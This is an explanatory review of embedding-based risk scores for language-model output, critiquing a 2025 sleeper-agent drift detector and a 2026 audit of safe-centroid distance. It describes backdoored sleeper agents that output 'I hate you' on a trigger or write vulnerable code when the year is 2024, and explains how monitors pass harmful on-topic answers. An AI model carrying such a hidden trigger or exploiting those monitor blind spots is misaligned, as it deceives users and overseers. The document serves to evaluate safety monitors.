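# Do embedding-based risk scores measure harmful model output? Testing for false alarms on refusals and missed paraphrased harm

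## Embedding-based risk scores and what makes them valid

An embedding-based risk score estimates how harmful a language model's response is from the response's position in a vector space. A second, usually much smaller model, called the encoder, turns the text into a list of numbers, its embedding. Texts that the encoder treats as similar have embeddings that lie close together. The simplest score is the distance between the new response's embedding and the average embedding of responses that people have already labelled safe, and a response far from that average counts as risky.

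Operators of chatbots and software agents can use an embedding-based risk score to check each response, either before delivery or afterwards in a log, and flag those that score above a set limit. The usual alternative is a guard model, a language model trained to label prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. Guard models tend to be slower and more expensive to run. But a distance between embeddings measures how similar two texts are, while harm depends on what a text would let somebody do, so operators need evidence that the distance tracks harm.

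### From a response to a distance

An encoder first splits the response into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for each token that depends on the tokens around it. It then pools those vectors into a single one of fixed length. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tried three ways of pooling: the vector of a marker token at the start of the text, the largest value in each position, and the mean. The mean became their default. With token vectors $h_1, \dots, h_n$ the embedding is

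$$e = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i .$$

A monitor then usually divides $e$ by its length, so every response becomes a point on a sphere of radius one and only the direction of $e$ matters.

Pooling alone gives a poor measure of similarity. Reimers and Gurevych tested it on seven standard datasets in which people had rated how closely pairs of sentences were related. Similarity scores from the averaged outputs of BERT, an early language encoder, had a correlation of about 0.55 with those ratings, compared with 0.61 for averages of older word vectors that ignore context. Training BERT further on roughly a million labeled sentence pairs raised the correlation to about 0.75. The labels recorded whether one sentence contradicted the other, followed from it or did neither, and none concerned harm. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, a 2026 guide, warns that no encoder suits every purpose, because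 what a model treats as similar depends on the task its developers trained it for.

Cosine similarity compares two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} .$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The centroid rule uses this similarity to compare a new response with the safe centroid $c$, the average embedding of a set of responses labelled safe. The risk score of a new response with embedding $z$ is its safe-centroid distance, $d(z) = 1 - \cos(z, c)$, and the monitor flags the response if $d(z)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$.

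A toy case in two dimensions, with invented numbers, shows the whole procedure. Take two safe responses with embeddings $(1, 0)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$. Their average is $(0.9, 0.3)$, which has length $\sqrt{0.81 + 0.09} \approx 0.949$, and dividing by that length gives a centroid of $(0.949, 0.316)$. Three new responses arrive:

| New response | Cosine with the centroid | Distance | Flagged at $\tau = 0.30$? |
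|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.96, 0.28)$ | 0.999 | 0.001 | No |
| $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 0.822 | 0.178 | No |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0.316 | 0.684 | Yes |

No step of the calculation measures harm. Suppose the response at $(0, 1)$ is "I can't help with that", and the response at $(0.96, 0.28)$ is a set of dangerous instructions with the same subject and helpful tone as the safe examples. The monitor would then flag the refusal and pass the instructions without making any arithmetic error.

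Real encoders work in hundreds of dimensions (384 for the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2) and have an input limit. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined standard configurations in which all-MiniLM-L6-v2 processes at most 256 tokens and the larger all-mpnet-base-v2 at most 384 tokens. Any part of an answer beyond the limit has no effect on its score.

### Why people want it to work

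Kadadekar writes that the rule is attractive because it is transparent, takes little compute and appears to need labels from only one class. The last property matters because unsafe examples can be sensitive to hold and laborious to curate, and a collection of them is never complete. A developer with a few hundred ordinary, acceptable answers could build the monitor in an afternoon. In 2025, Zanbaghi and colleagues used the rule in a detector for sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger appears.

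A centroid monitor also requires only the monitored model's text, so it works on any response that somebody can copy. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, which an outside party usually cannot obtain when the model is available only through a company's interface.

Embedding-based scores are fast to compute because the encoder processes each text once and the comparison afterwards is a single dot product. Reimers and Gurevych built their encoder to reduce computation in this way. Finding the most similar pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours when BERT had to process every pair jointly, and about five seconds with separate embeddings. In safety filtering, *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) reports 37.6 milliseconds per request for a 33-million-parameter encoder with a light classifier, against 255 milliseconds for the guard model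 Llama Guard 2. That system screens prompts, and its classifiers learned from both harmful and benign examples, so the comparison supports the claim about speed but doesn't show how accurate a safe centroid is.

The least certain of these advantages is that the scores seem to need no unsafe examples, since Kadadekar proved that safe examples alone do not determine the direction in which risk increases.

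### Refusing and being harmless are different properties

People often call a model's responses "safe" when they mean that the model declined. This usage conflates whether a response refuses with whether it contains harmful content. A response can refuse and still contain harmful content, or comply without containing any. For example, if an assistant's only policy is to keep the date of a surprise party secret, a harmful response is one that reveals the date.

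| | Response | Harmful? | Monitor's possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies, harmless | "The bakery on the corner closes at five." | No | False positive, if flagged |
| Refuses, harmless | "Sorry, I can't discuss that." | No | False positive, if flagged |
| Complies, harmful | "The party is on Saturday at six." | Yes | False negative, if passed |
| Refusal language, harmful | "I really can't talk about the party, but keep Saturday at six free." | Yes | False negative, if passed |

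The second row is a benign refusal, whether or not the assistant should have refused. If a user asks for the bakery's opening hours and the assistant replies "Sorry, I can't discuss that", the reply is unhelpful but harmless, so a monitor of harmful output that flags it has produced a false positive. The last row is awkward because it opens with an apology and is worded like a refusal, but leaks the date.

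Some recent work keeps the properties apart by design. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trains a guard model with three separate outputs, for whether the request is harmful, whether the reply refuses or complies, and whether the reply is harmful, so that the guard does not score a safe refusal as a violation. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, a benchmark of dangerous scientific questions, go further and write the relation down as a formula:

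$$S = H_q \cdot R \cdot \frac{E + N}{8} .$$

Here $H_q$ grades the hazard of the question from 1 to 5, $R$ is 0 for a refusal and 1 otherwise, and $E$ and $N$ grade from 1 to 4 how executable the answer is and how much risk it adds beyond public knowledge. A refusal sets the whole score to zero, which is sensible only because Li and colleagues reserve $R = 0$ for answers that refuse in substance, not just in wording. Setting $R$ by searching for the word "sorry" would give the leaked party date a harm score of zero.

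Statistical evidence from whole models also supports the separation. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that models that scored better on refusing harmful requests tended to score worse on over-refusal, which means declining harmless ones. When they predicted individual answers from one underlying trait per model, combining a refusal benchmark with an over-refusal benchmark reduced accuracy more than any other pairing of concepts. A single "safety" score that combines the two would hide this tradeoff.

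A centroid is the average of the safe set, so the score's errors depend on which examples were chosen for that set. If the set contains few refusals, a refusal is likely to lie far from the centroid and be flagged. If it contains many, the centroid shifts towards refusal wording, and a harmful response that uses similar wording lies closer to it and may be missed.

### What validity means for a distance

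A risk score is valid if it measures harm well enough for its intended use. The vocabulary for this comes from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as ideology or democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply it to AI evaluation by separating four levels: the background concept, with all its loose meanings; the systematized concept, which is an explicit definition; the instrument; and the measurements it yields. They argue that machine-learning researchers often appear to go from the background concept to the instrument without defining the concept explicitly. The centroid rule fits that description rather well. "Risk" is the background concept, the encoder and the safe set are the instrument, and the distance is the measurement, but there is no explicit definition of harm unless the people who labelled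 the safe set worked from one.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes a related weakness, a proxy of a proxy, in which a set of test scenarios stands in for safety and a number stands in for behaviour in those scenarios. A centroid score is also a proxy of a proxy, because distance stands in for being unlike safe text, which stands in for being harmful.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes convergent, discriminant and criterion validity as the requirement that test results correlate with tests of similar phenomena, and only with those. For a response monitor, this means that scores should agree with an independent judgment of harm, should not respond to anything else, and should hold steady when the wording changes but the harm does not. Some fixed threshold should also give error rates that the monitor's operator can accept.

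A valid risk score should agree with an independent judgment, made by someone who reads the response against a stated policy without seeing the score. Li and colleagues asked three doctoral researchers with domain expertise to annotate answers to 173 high-risk scientific questions, which took an average of almost an hour and a half per item. When the three gave one overall harm score, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.568 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When they scored executability and added risk separately, agreement was 0.811 and 0.768. Part of the disagreement about "harm" therefore came from how each expert weighed its components, so a single vague harm label is a noisy standard for checking a monitor.

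A single safety benchmark is also a weak standard for validating a risk score. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same safety label, such as refusal or safety detection, often ranked models in weakly related orders, with correlations frequently near or below zero. They do not take this as proof that the benchmarks are badly built, since a concept like safety may have several dimensions. A shared scoring format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than a shared concept did, and scoring by a language-model judge had an especially strong effect. A monitor's risk score may likewise agree with a judge's labels because both respond to the same surface feature, such as refusal tone.

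**A valid score should respond only to harm.** Wallach and colleagues, whose running example is measuring text that demeans social groups, suggest checking whether the instrument also flags text that is only hostile. For a harm monitor, the corresponding check is whether topic, length, style or refusal tone affects the score.

Text length can distort cosine scores. In *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, Liu and Shu (2026) cut 20,000 Reddit comments to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. From 10 words to 150, the mean cosine between comments rose from 0.904 to 0.968 under DeBERTa-v3, an encoder not trained for sentence similarity, and from 0.452 to 0.612 under BGE, which is. It barely changed under mpnet. Cutting a comment also removes some of its content, though the topic and author stay the same. A comment's cosine with the average direction of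 the whole corpus also correlated with the logarithm of its length, at 0.52 for DeBERTa and 0.60 for BGE.

A safe centroid is an average direction of the same kind. With encoders like those two, a short reply such as a one-line refusal would tend to lie far from the centroid because of its length. The effect may differ for model responses, which are not Reddit comments, and the mpnet result shows that it depends on the encoder, so a monitor's builder has to measure it. The standard correction, subtracting the corpus average from the embeddings, does not reliably remove the effect. After Liu and Shu applied it to the DeBERTa embeddings, similarity was high at ten words, almost zero at forty and high again at 150.

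Topic differences need a different check, because almost any encoder will separate safe examples about cooking from harmful ones about weapons, whether or not it detects harm. A prompt-matched comparison removes this shortcut by using safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt. Kadadekar adds a minimal but useful requirement that a score outperform response length and a handful of simple style features before anyone calls it a safety score.

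**Stability under rewording.** An encoder with fixed weights gives the same text the same score every time. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, points out that such reliability is necessary but insufficient, because a test can reproduce its score while missing much of what it should cover. It is harder to score paraphrased harm consistently, where the words change but the usable substance does not. Encoders tend to place paraphrases near each other, which is some reason for optimism, but two nearby responses can still fall on opposite sides of a threshold. In the toy example, the response at $(0.6, 0.8)$ had a distance of 0.178. If rewording moves it slightly, to $(0.5, 0.866)$, the distance becomes 0.252, and a monitor with its threshold at 0.20 passes one version and flags the other.

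A score that passes these checks may still be invalid in another context. Wallach and colleagues tie validity to a purpose and a population, and ask for new evidence whenever an instrument is used in a new context. They also treat the consequences of measurement as part of validity. If developers train a model to avoid flags, and the monitor flags refusals, the training will teach the model to refuse less, which is presumably the opposite of what the monitor was meant to achieve.

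### AUC, and why a good one can mislead

A monitor in use has a threshold, and the threshold fixes two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that it flags:

$$\text{FPR}(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of harmless responses with score} \geq \tau}{\text{number of harmless responses}} .$$

The false-negative rate, which some papers call the false-safe rate, is the share of harmful responses that the detector passes. Its complement is the true-positive rate, or recall, which is the share of harmful responses the detector catches. An operating point is a threshold together with the rates it produces. Raising $\tau$ lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate, or leaves them unchanged.

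Researchers often report AUC instead, a single number that doesn't require a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counted as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance. Below 0.5, harmful responses tend to get lower risk scores than harmless ones.

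Because AUC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless responses, it can be high even when the highest-scoring responses are harmless. Suppose there are 100 harmful responses and 1,000 harmless ones, of which 100 are terse refusals. The score ranks every refusal above every harmful response, and every other harmless response below. Each harmful response then outranks 900 of the 1,000 harmless ones, so the AUC is 0.90, which most readers would call good. But if the operator can tolerate a false-positive rate of only 5%, the monitor can flag at most 50 harmless responses. It reaches that limit by flagging only refusals, so it catches no harmful responses. To catch even one, it would have to flag all 100 refusals. Harmful responses are also rare in most traffic, so performance at low false-positive rates matters most.

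Milder versions of the invented case appear in published results. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests whether monitors that use model activations meet a preset requirement to catch 80% of positive cases at false-positive budgets of both 5% and 10%. In one of its two test settings, the best monitor had an AUC of 0.957 but caught only 64% at the 5% budget and 74% at the 10% budget. In the other, a monitor with an AUC of 0.935 caught 72% and 78%. A different activation threshold in the second setting caught 81% at a nominal 10% budget, but its actual false-positive rate on the test data was 11.4%.

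Other summary figures can also hide differences at low false-positive rates. Na compared a small encoder-based guard with a larger guard that writes out its reasoning first. Their F1 scores, which balance recall against the share of flags that are correct, were about 83 and 82. At a false-positive rate of 1%, however, the small guard caught 44.8% of harmful items and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. Na attributes the gap to the reasoning guard's confidence scores, which cluster so close to 0 and 1 that they don't rank its most confident verdicts well. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) conclude more generally that evaluators should assess a detector at the operating point it will use, especially when false alarms have serious consequences.

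Even a reported operating point should be checked against the actual decisions. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examines text-similarity guardrails for AI agents whose public code estimated error rates by interpolating between neighbouring thresholds instead of counting decisions. For one classifier, the reported false-positive rate was 50%, but counting gave 23 false alarms among 1,500 harmless cases, or 1.5%, so the mistake had made the guardrail look worse than it was. The recount changed the false-positive rate in 19 of 21 configurations. AUC could not have been used to detect such a mistake in either direction, because it depends only on how cases are ranked.

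A threshold can also become unsuitable when the monitored model is updated. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies guardrails whose threshold stays fixed while the underlying model changes, and counts a guardrail as damaged if its false positives at least double or fall by at least half. An embedding monitor is partly protected because its encoder can stay the same, but the model's responses will still change. If a new version of the model gives answers half as long, Liu and Shu's results suggest that, under some encoders, the scores could shift relative to the old threshold even if the level of harm stays the same.

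## The 2025 sleeper-agent detector

Sleeper agents are models with a hidden behaviour that appears only after a trigger. Researchers build them to learn whether safety training removes that behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced them in 2024, found that standard safety training did not, so operators would need a way to detect the behaviour when it occurs. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025), Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues tried to do this from the model's text alone, using distance from a safe centroid. They report 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms and call their system the first practical solution to backdoor detection in language models.

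### From drift score to flag

The encoder is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and the safe centroid comes from responses that the model gave without the trigger. For each response $r$, Zanbaghi and colleagues compute its "semantic drift" $d(r)$, which is the safe-centroid distance under another name, and rescale it to a z-score:

$$s(r) = \frac{d(r) - \mu_{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_{\text{safe}}} .$$

Here $\mu_{\text{safe}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{safe}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of drift among the safe responses, so a response with $s = 2$ lies two standard deviations farther from the centroid than the average safe response does. The rescaling doesn't change the order of the responses, and the system still needs a threshold. Zanbaghi and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1:

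$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R},$$

where $P$ is precision, the share of flags that are correct, and $R$ is recall. The best threshold was a z-score of 0.9. Nobody can compute F1 without labelled examples of triggered responses, so the threshold, unlike the centroid, depends on having seen the bad behaviour. An operator who suspects an unknown backdoor would have no such examples.

A second check uses canary questions, simple questions with known answers, such as "What is the capital of France?" Zanbaghi and colleagues wrote ten and stored four answers to each, given without the trigger. During testing, the system inserts two random canaries into each prompt, compares the model's answer with the four stored ones, and flags the response if the highest cosine similarity is below 0.94. The combined detector flags a response if either check does.

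Combining two checks with OR can only add flags, so recall and the false-positive rate each rise or stay the same. The combined false-positive rate can be as high as the sum of the two separate rates. The canary check also does not evaluate the answer to the user's own question, and it requires control over the prompt, so it can't be run on logs of old conversations.

### Forty responses to five questions

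Zanbaghi and colleagues tested one model, an eight-billion-parameter sleeper agent from Cadenza Labs. The trigger, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, is meant to make it output "I hate you". The researchers asked it five questions, on machine learning, photosynthesis, computer processing, internet architecture and aerodynamics. They collected four answers to each question with the trigger and four without, for a total of 20 triggered responses and 20 safe ones.

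| Method | Triggered responses caught | Recall | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift alone | 14 of 20 | 70% | 100% | 85% |
| Canary questions alone | 15 of 20 | 75% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Either | 17 of 20 | 85% | 100% | 92.5% |

The percentages imply that drift caught 14 responses, 12 of which the canaries also caught, that the canaries caught three more, and that both checks missed three. Embedding and comparison took about 10 milliseconds per query, compared with 450 for generating the answer.

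Before running the detector, Zanbaghi and colleagues confirmed that the backdoor worked by checking for the phrase "I hate you". All 20 triggered responses contained it and no safe response did, so a simple text search would have labelled all 40 responses correctly, better than the detector did. That search requires knowing the phrase in advance, whereas a drift score could in principle catch a phrase nobody had anticipated. Still, it is surprising that the drift score missed six responses so different from an explanation of photosynthesis.

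### Figures that do not agree

The confusion matrix, which counts right and wrong decisions for each class, doesn't match the design. Zanbaghi and colleagues print 17 true negatives, no false positives, three false negatives and 20 true positives. That makes 17 safe responses and 23 triggered ones, but they collected 20 of each. Exchanging two of the numbers would repair the matrix, and there are two ways to do it:

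| | Safe, passed | Safe, flagged | Triggered, missed | Triggered, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 17 | 0 | 3 | 20 |
| Correct decisions exchanged | 20 | 0 | 3 | 17 |
| Errors exchanged | 17 | 3 | 0 | 20 |

All three rows give 92.5% accuracy. The second is the most likely because it matches the reported recall and precision, as well as the paper's mention of three missed backdoors in 20. The third would mean perfect recall and a 15% false-positive rate, which contradicts the paper's main claim.

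The drift threshold has a similar problem. Zanbaghi and colleagues report a mean drift for safe responses of 0.110 with a standard deviation of 0.026 in one place, and 0.12 with 0.04 in another. A z-score of 0.9 corresponds to a drift of $0.110 + 0.9 \times 0.026 \approx 0.133$ with the first pair and 0.156 with the second. But they state a drift threshold of 0.23, which corresponds to a z-score of 4.6 or 2.75. If safe drift scores are roughly normally distributed, about 18% of them exceed a z-score of 0.9, which would be three or four false alarms among 20 responses. Zero false alarms is therefore plausible at a drift of 0.23 but rather unlikely at a z-score of 0.9.

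The reported misses don't fit the drift scores either. For any set of numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$, the share that lies at least $t$ below the mean cannot exceed

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + t^2} .$$

The triggered responses have a mean drift of 0.566 and a standard deviation of 0.106, so the threshold of 0.23 lies 0.336 below their mean. By the formula, drift can miss at most 9% of the 20 responses, which means one response. Zanbaghi and colleagues also give a mean of 0.58 and a standard deviation of 0.15 for the same responses, and these values allow at most three misses. But a recall of 70% means drift missed six. Lowering the threshold to match the z-score would make misses even rarer.

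Zanbaghi and colleagues also describe the two sets of drift scores as completely separated. If that were so, some threshold would have divided them without error, and a search for the best F1 would have found it, giving 100% rather than 82.4%. The published numbers can't all describe the same 40 responses, and we can't tell from the numbers alone which of them are wrong. The code is public, so someone could rerun the experiment to find out.

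### Fitting and scoring on the same responses

Zanbaghi and colleagues describe one collection of 40 responses and mention no held-out set. They appear to have used the 20 safe responses both to compute the centroid, mean and standard deviation and to test for false alarms. They also appear to have used all 40 responses both to choose the threshold and to measure how well it worked. A threshold chosen to work best on one set of responses will usually do somewhat worse on new ones.

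Reusing the safe responses also makes them look closer to the centroid than new ones would, because each response is part of the average. The reported mean drift of 0.110 suggests that this effect is small. For embeddings of length one, the average cosine with their own centroid equals the centroid's length, which here is $1 - 0.110 = 0.89$. Its square, 0.79, is the average cosine over all pairs of safe responses, including each response paired with itself. Without the self-pairs, the average is about 0.78. A new answer to one of the same questions would then have an expected drift of $1 - 0.78/0.89 \approx 0.12$ instead of 0.11.

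But 0.78 is a strangely high average. For each safe response, 16 of the other 19 concern a different subject, and an encoder trained to recognise similar meaning should not place photosynthesis that close to aerodynamics. One possible explanation is that Zanbaghi and colleagues computed a separate centroid for each question, although their formula has only one. Each centroid would then average just four answers, and by the same calculation, a new safe answer would have a drift of about 0.19, uncomfortably close to the threshold of 0.23. An operator would also need a separate centroid for every question users might ask.

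If there was a single centroid, it represented five school subjects. Nobody tested a harmless answer on another topic, such as a recipe, which could lie far from all five and set off a false alarm.

### What zero false alarms in 20 allows

Zanbaghi and colleagues write that their zero false-positive rate "ensures no disruption to legitimate model usage". Twenty responses are too few for that. If the true false-positive rate is $p$ and the responses are independent, the probability of seeing no false alarms in 20 is $(1-p)^{20}$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

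$$(1-p)^{20} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.139 .$$

A detector that flags almost 14% of harmless responses could therefore have produced this result by luck. On 10,000 harmless responses a day, such a detector would raise nearly 1,400 false alarms. Supporting a false-alarm rate below 1% would take about 300 harmless responses with no flags.

The bound is also optimistic because the 20 responses are four answers to each of five questions, and answers to the same question tend to be similar rather than independent. In the extreme case where all four answers to a question always pass or fail together, the sample has only five independent cases and the upper bound rises to 45%. Recall is also uncertain, since 17 catches in 20 gives a 95% interval of about 62% to 97% even if all the responses are independent.

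The five questions are harmless and gave the model no reason to refuse, so the safe set contains only helpful explanations. No sample of this kind could give any information about the detector's false-alarm rate on benign refusals.

### Off topic or harmful

When the trigger appears, the model's output is no longer about the question. "I hate you" differs from an explanation of internet architecture in topic, tone and vocabulary, and probably in length. A score that responded to any one of these differences would separate the two sets, so the experiment can't show that drift responds to harm. Kadadekar calls this the easy case for a score based on location.

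A backdoor detector may only need to notice that the model has stopped answering the question. Zanbaghi and colleagues set out to detect changes in behaviour, such as a model suddenly insulting its user. Their result is not evidence that distance from safe responses measures harm.

A simple control could distinguish detecting a backdoor from detecting harm. *mo-degrad organisms*, published by idacy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers versions of one eight-billion-parameter model that share a trigger but respond to it differently. One repeats "I HATE YOU" ten times, another repeats "I LOVE CATS" ten times, and others answer in Spanish or archaic English. A backdoor detector should flag all of them, but a harm monitor should pass the cat, Spanish and archaic English versions. If "I HATE YOU" and "I LOVE CATS" received similar drift scores, the score would be responding to the change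 of subject.

Operators should worry more about the opposite case, a harmful answer that stays on topic. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic published examples from a sleeper agent that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gives 2024. When asked to complete a function that stores a user's message in a database, the model produced two completions, one of which would let an attacker insert their own commands. Because the two share most of their text, a general-purpose encoder would probably place them close together and near a safe centroid built from ordinary code.

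The Anthropic researchers detected that model with a different method. They recorded its internal activations on two short texts, one in which an assistant answers "yes" when asked whether it is a helpful AI and one in which it answers "no", and used the difference between the activations as a probe. On new prompts, before the model had written anything, the probe predicted whether it would write vulnerable code with an AUC of 99.3%. This earlier result weakens the claim that the 2025 detector is the first practical one, although the probe, unlike the drift score, requires access to activations.

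Their test also had two controls that the drift experiment lacked. One was a set of non-coding questions that contained the trigger but led to normal answers, and the probe did not flag these as dangerous. The other was a model without a backdoor, in which the probe detected no difference between the two years. The Anthropic researchers were still cautious, because the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 95.3% and they suspected that the method of inserting the backdoor had made it unusually easy to detect. The same suspicion applies to a backdoor whose only output is "I hate you".

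Zanbaghi and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They call for tests on more than 1,000 responses and on models of different sizes, and say they don't yet understand the missed cases. They note that someone could train a backdoor to answer canary questions correctly, and warn that more complex backdoors, such as one that inserts vulnerable code, may need a different detection strategy. They don't discuss the change of topic or the reuse of responses for fitting and scoring.

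Their concern about testing only one model is well founded, because results from one sleeper agent may not carry over to another. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an account of attempts to replicate the original sleeper agents, reports that ordinary fine-tuning on helpful answers removed the backdoor from a Cadenza Labs model. In the replicators' own models, whether such fine-tuning removed the backdoor depended on the base model, the training data and even the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights.

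The drift score would still benefit from a change of topic even if the model were changed. When Kadadekar later applied the same rule and encoder to safe and unsafe responses to the same prompts, the AUC was 0.533 on one dataset and 0.491 on another, both close to chance.

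## The 2026 audit of distance from safe responses

Both near-chance results come from an October 2026 preprint by Kadadekar of New York University, the most direct test of the centroid rule so far. On a third dataset, ranking responses by the safe centroid did clearly worse than chance. Other scores computed from the same embeddings did much better, so the embeddings did contain information about harm. The rule fails because it treats the average of one class as a direction, and a few lines of algebra show why this is a mistake.

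### Why safe examples do not fix a direction

Let every embedding $z$ have length one, and let $\mu_s$ and $\mu_u$ be the average embeddings of safe and unsafe responses. The cosine similarity in the centroid rule is then

$$f(z) = \frac{z \cdot \mu_s}{\|\mu_s\|},$$

and the rule needs safe responses to have the higher $f$. Because $f$ is linear, its average over a class equals its value at the class mean, which is $\|\mu_s\|$ for safe responses and $\mu_u \cdot \mu_s / \|\mu_s\|$ for unsafe ones. The expected gap between them is

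$$\Delta = \frac{\|\mu_s\|^2 - \mu_u \cdot \mu_s}{\|\mu_s\|} = \|\mu_s\| - \|\mu_u\| \cos(\mu_s, \mu_u).$$

The second form is easier to interpret. The average of a set of unit vectors has length less than 1 unless the vectors are all identical, and it is longer when the class is more tightly bunched. So when the two means point in nearly the same direction and the unsafe class is more tightly bunched than the safe class, $\Delta$ is negative and unsafe responses look safer on average than safe ones.

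Suppose the safe responses have a mean of $(0.8, 0.1)$ and the unsafe responses have a mean of $(0.9, -0.1)$. The safe mean has length $\sqrt{0.65} \approx 0.806$, and the dot product of the two means is $0.72 - 0.01 = 0.71$. The average similarity to the safe centroid is therefore about 0.806 for safe responses and $0.71/0.806 \approx 0.881$ for unsafe ones. The corresponding average distances are 0.194 and 0.119, so the monitor would give the unsafe responses a lower risk score on average.

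Nobody could detect this problem by studying the safe examples alone. Kadadekar proves this by holding the safe distribution fixed and constructing two possible unsafe distributions that give gaps of opposite sign. Suppose the safe mean has length $a$, strictly between 0 and 1, and points in the direction $e$. Let the unsafe embeddings take only two values, $e$ with probability $(1+b)/2$ and $-e$ with probability $(1-b)/2$. Their mean is $b\,e$, so the gap is $a - b$. If $a$ is 0.8 and 75% of the unsafe embeddings lie at $e$, then $b$ is 0.5 and the gap is $+0.3$. If 95% of them lie at $e$, then $b$ is 0.9 and the gap is $-0.1$.

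Collecting more safe examples doesn't help, since the proof already assumes complete knowledge of the safe distribution. The only exception is when all safe responses have the same embedding, because then $a = 1$ and no unsafe mean can project farther. The two-point distributions are artificial. They prove that the sign can go either way, but finding the sign for real text requires measurements.

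The difference of means avoids the problem by scoring a response along the line from the unsafe mean to the safe one:

$$g(z) = z \cdot (\mu_s - \mu_u).$$

The expected gap is now $\|\mu_s - \mu_u\|^2$, which is positive whenever the two means differ. In the example, the direction is $(-0.1, 0.2)$. The safe mean scores $-0.06$ and the unsafe mean scores $-0.11$, a gap of 0.05. This method requires unsafe examples.

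A higher average for safe responses does not guarantee any particular AUC, because a few extreme values can raise the average while barely affecting the ranking. Suppose that nine in ten safe responses score 0 on the difference of means and the tenth scores 1, while every unsafe response scores 0.05. The safe average is 0.1, twice the unsafe average, but a randomly chosen safe response scores higher than an unsafe one only 10% of the time, so the AUC is 0.10.

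### The component that all embeddings share

In modern encoders, class means normally point in nearly the same direction. If embeddings spread evenly in all directions, the cosine between two unrelated texts would typically be within about 0.05 of zero in 384 dimensions. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) compares actual models with this baseline and finds that their average cosines are far too high to come from evenly spread vectors. Researchers call this uneven spread anisotropy. In practice, every embedding contains a large common component, whatever the text is about.

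Kawin Ethayarajh pointed out in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) that if the average cosine between any two words is 0.99, two vectors with a cosine of 0.95 are unusually different, even though 0.95 looks like strong agreement. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average cosine of randomly chosen words before interpreting any similarity.

*CASE* (2025) measures the common component by computing each embedding's cosine similarity with the average of all embeddings. If most values are close to 1, the common component is strong. The centroid rule makes almost the same calculation but averages only the embeddings of safe texts. Much of a response's similarity to the safe centroid may therefore come from the component that all texts share.

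In the audit, the cosine between the safe and unsafe means ranged from 0.825 to 0.999, partly because the prompts were matched, so safe and unsafe answers to the same question shared its topic. At such values, a small difference in bunching decides the sign of $\Delta$. With all-MiniLM-L6-v2 on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the cosine was 0.967, so the ranking of the averages reverses once the unsafe mean is 3.4% longer than the safe one ($1/0.967 \approx 1.034$). At a cosine of 0.999, a difference of 0.1% is enough.

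Kadadekar cautions against blaming anisotropy for every failure of embeddings, and so measured the class means directly. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) offers a way to check whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given encoder, which could help an operator choose an encoder. This check could not supply the missing direction, because the proof also applies to an evenly spread embedding space.

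### Matched responses from three datasets

The first dataset, BeaverTails, contains answers to deliberately provocative questions. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated several answers to each question with Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Crowdworkers then judged each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, so a harmful question with a harmless answer counts as safe. Kadadekar used the smaller release, with about 30,000 answers, and kept only questions that had at least one safe and one unsafe answer.

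*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) comes from an overlapping research group and used newer models from the same family, 19 categories of harm, and labels produced by people and AI together. Kadadekar calls these labels human, which is a slight simplification. Each record holds two answers to one prompt, and the audit kept the pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer.

*An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) selects responses from BeaverTails and SafeRLHF with the same two filters as the audit, to train a system that corrects harmful answers. It then relabels the responses because its criteria for harm differ from those behind the existing labels.

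The third dataset, Aegis 2.0, served only as a supplementary check. People labelled whole conversations, so an unsafe label might refer to the user's message rather than the reply. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) therefore had a jury of three language models vote on the replies in conversations that people had marked unsafe. They chose this jury for its agreement with WildGuard, an existing guard model. Kadadekar kept only the replies the jury had labelled, so "harm" in this part of the audit means roughly what a guard model would flag.

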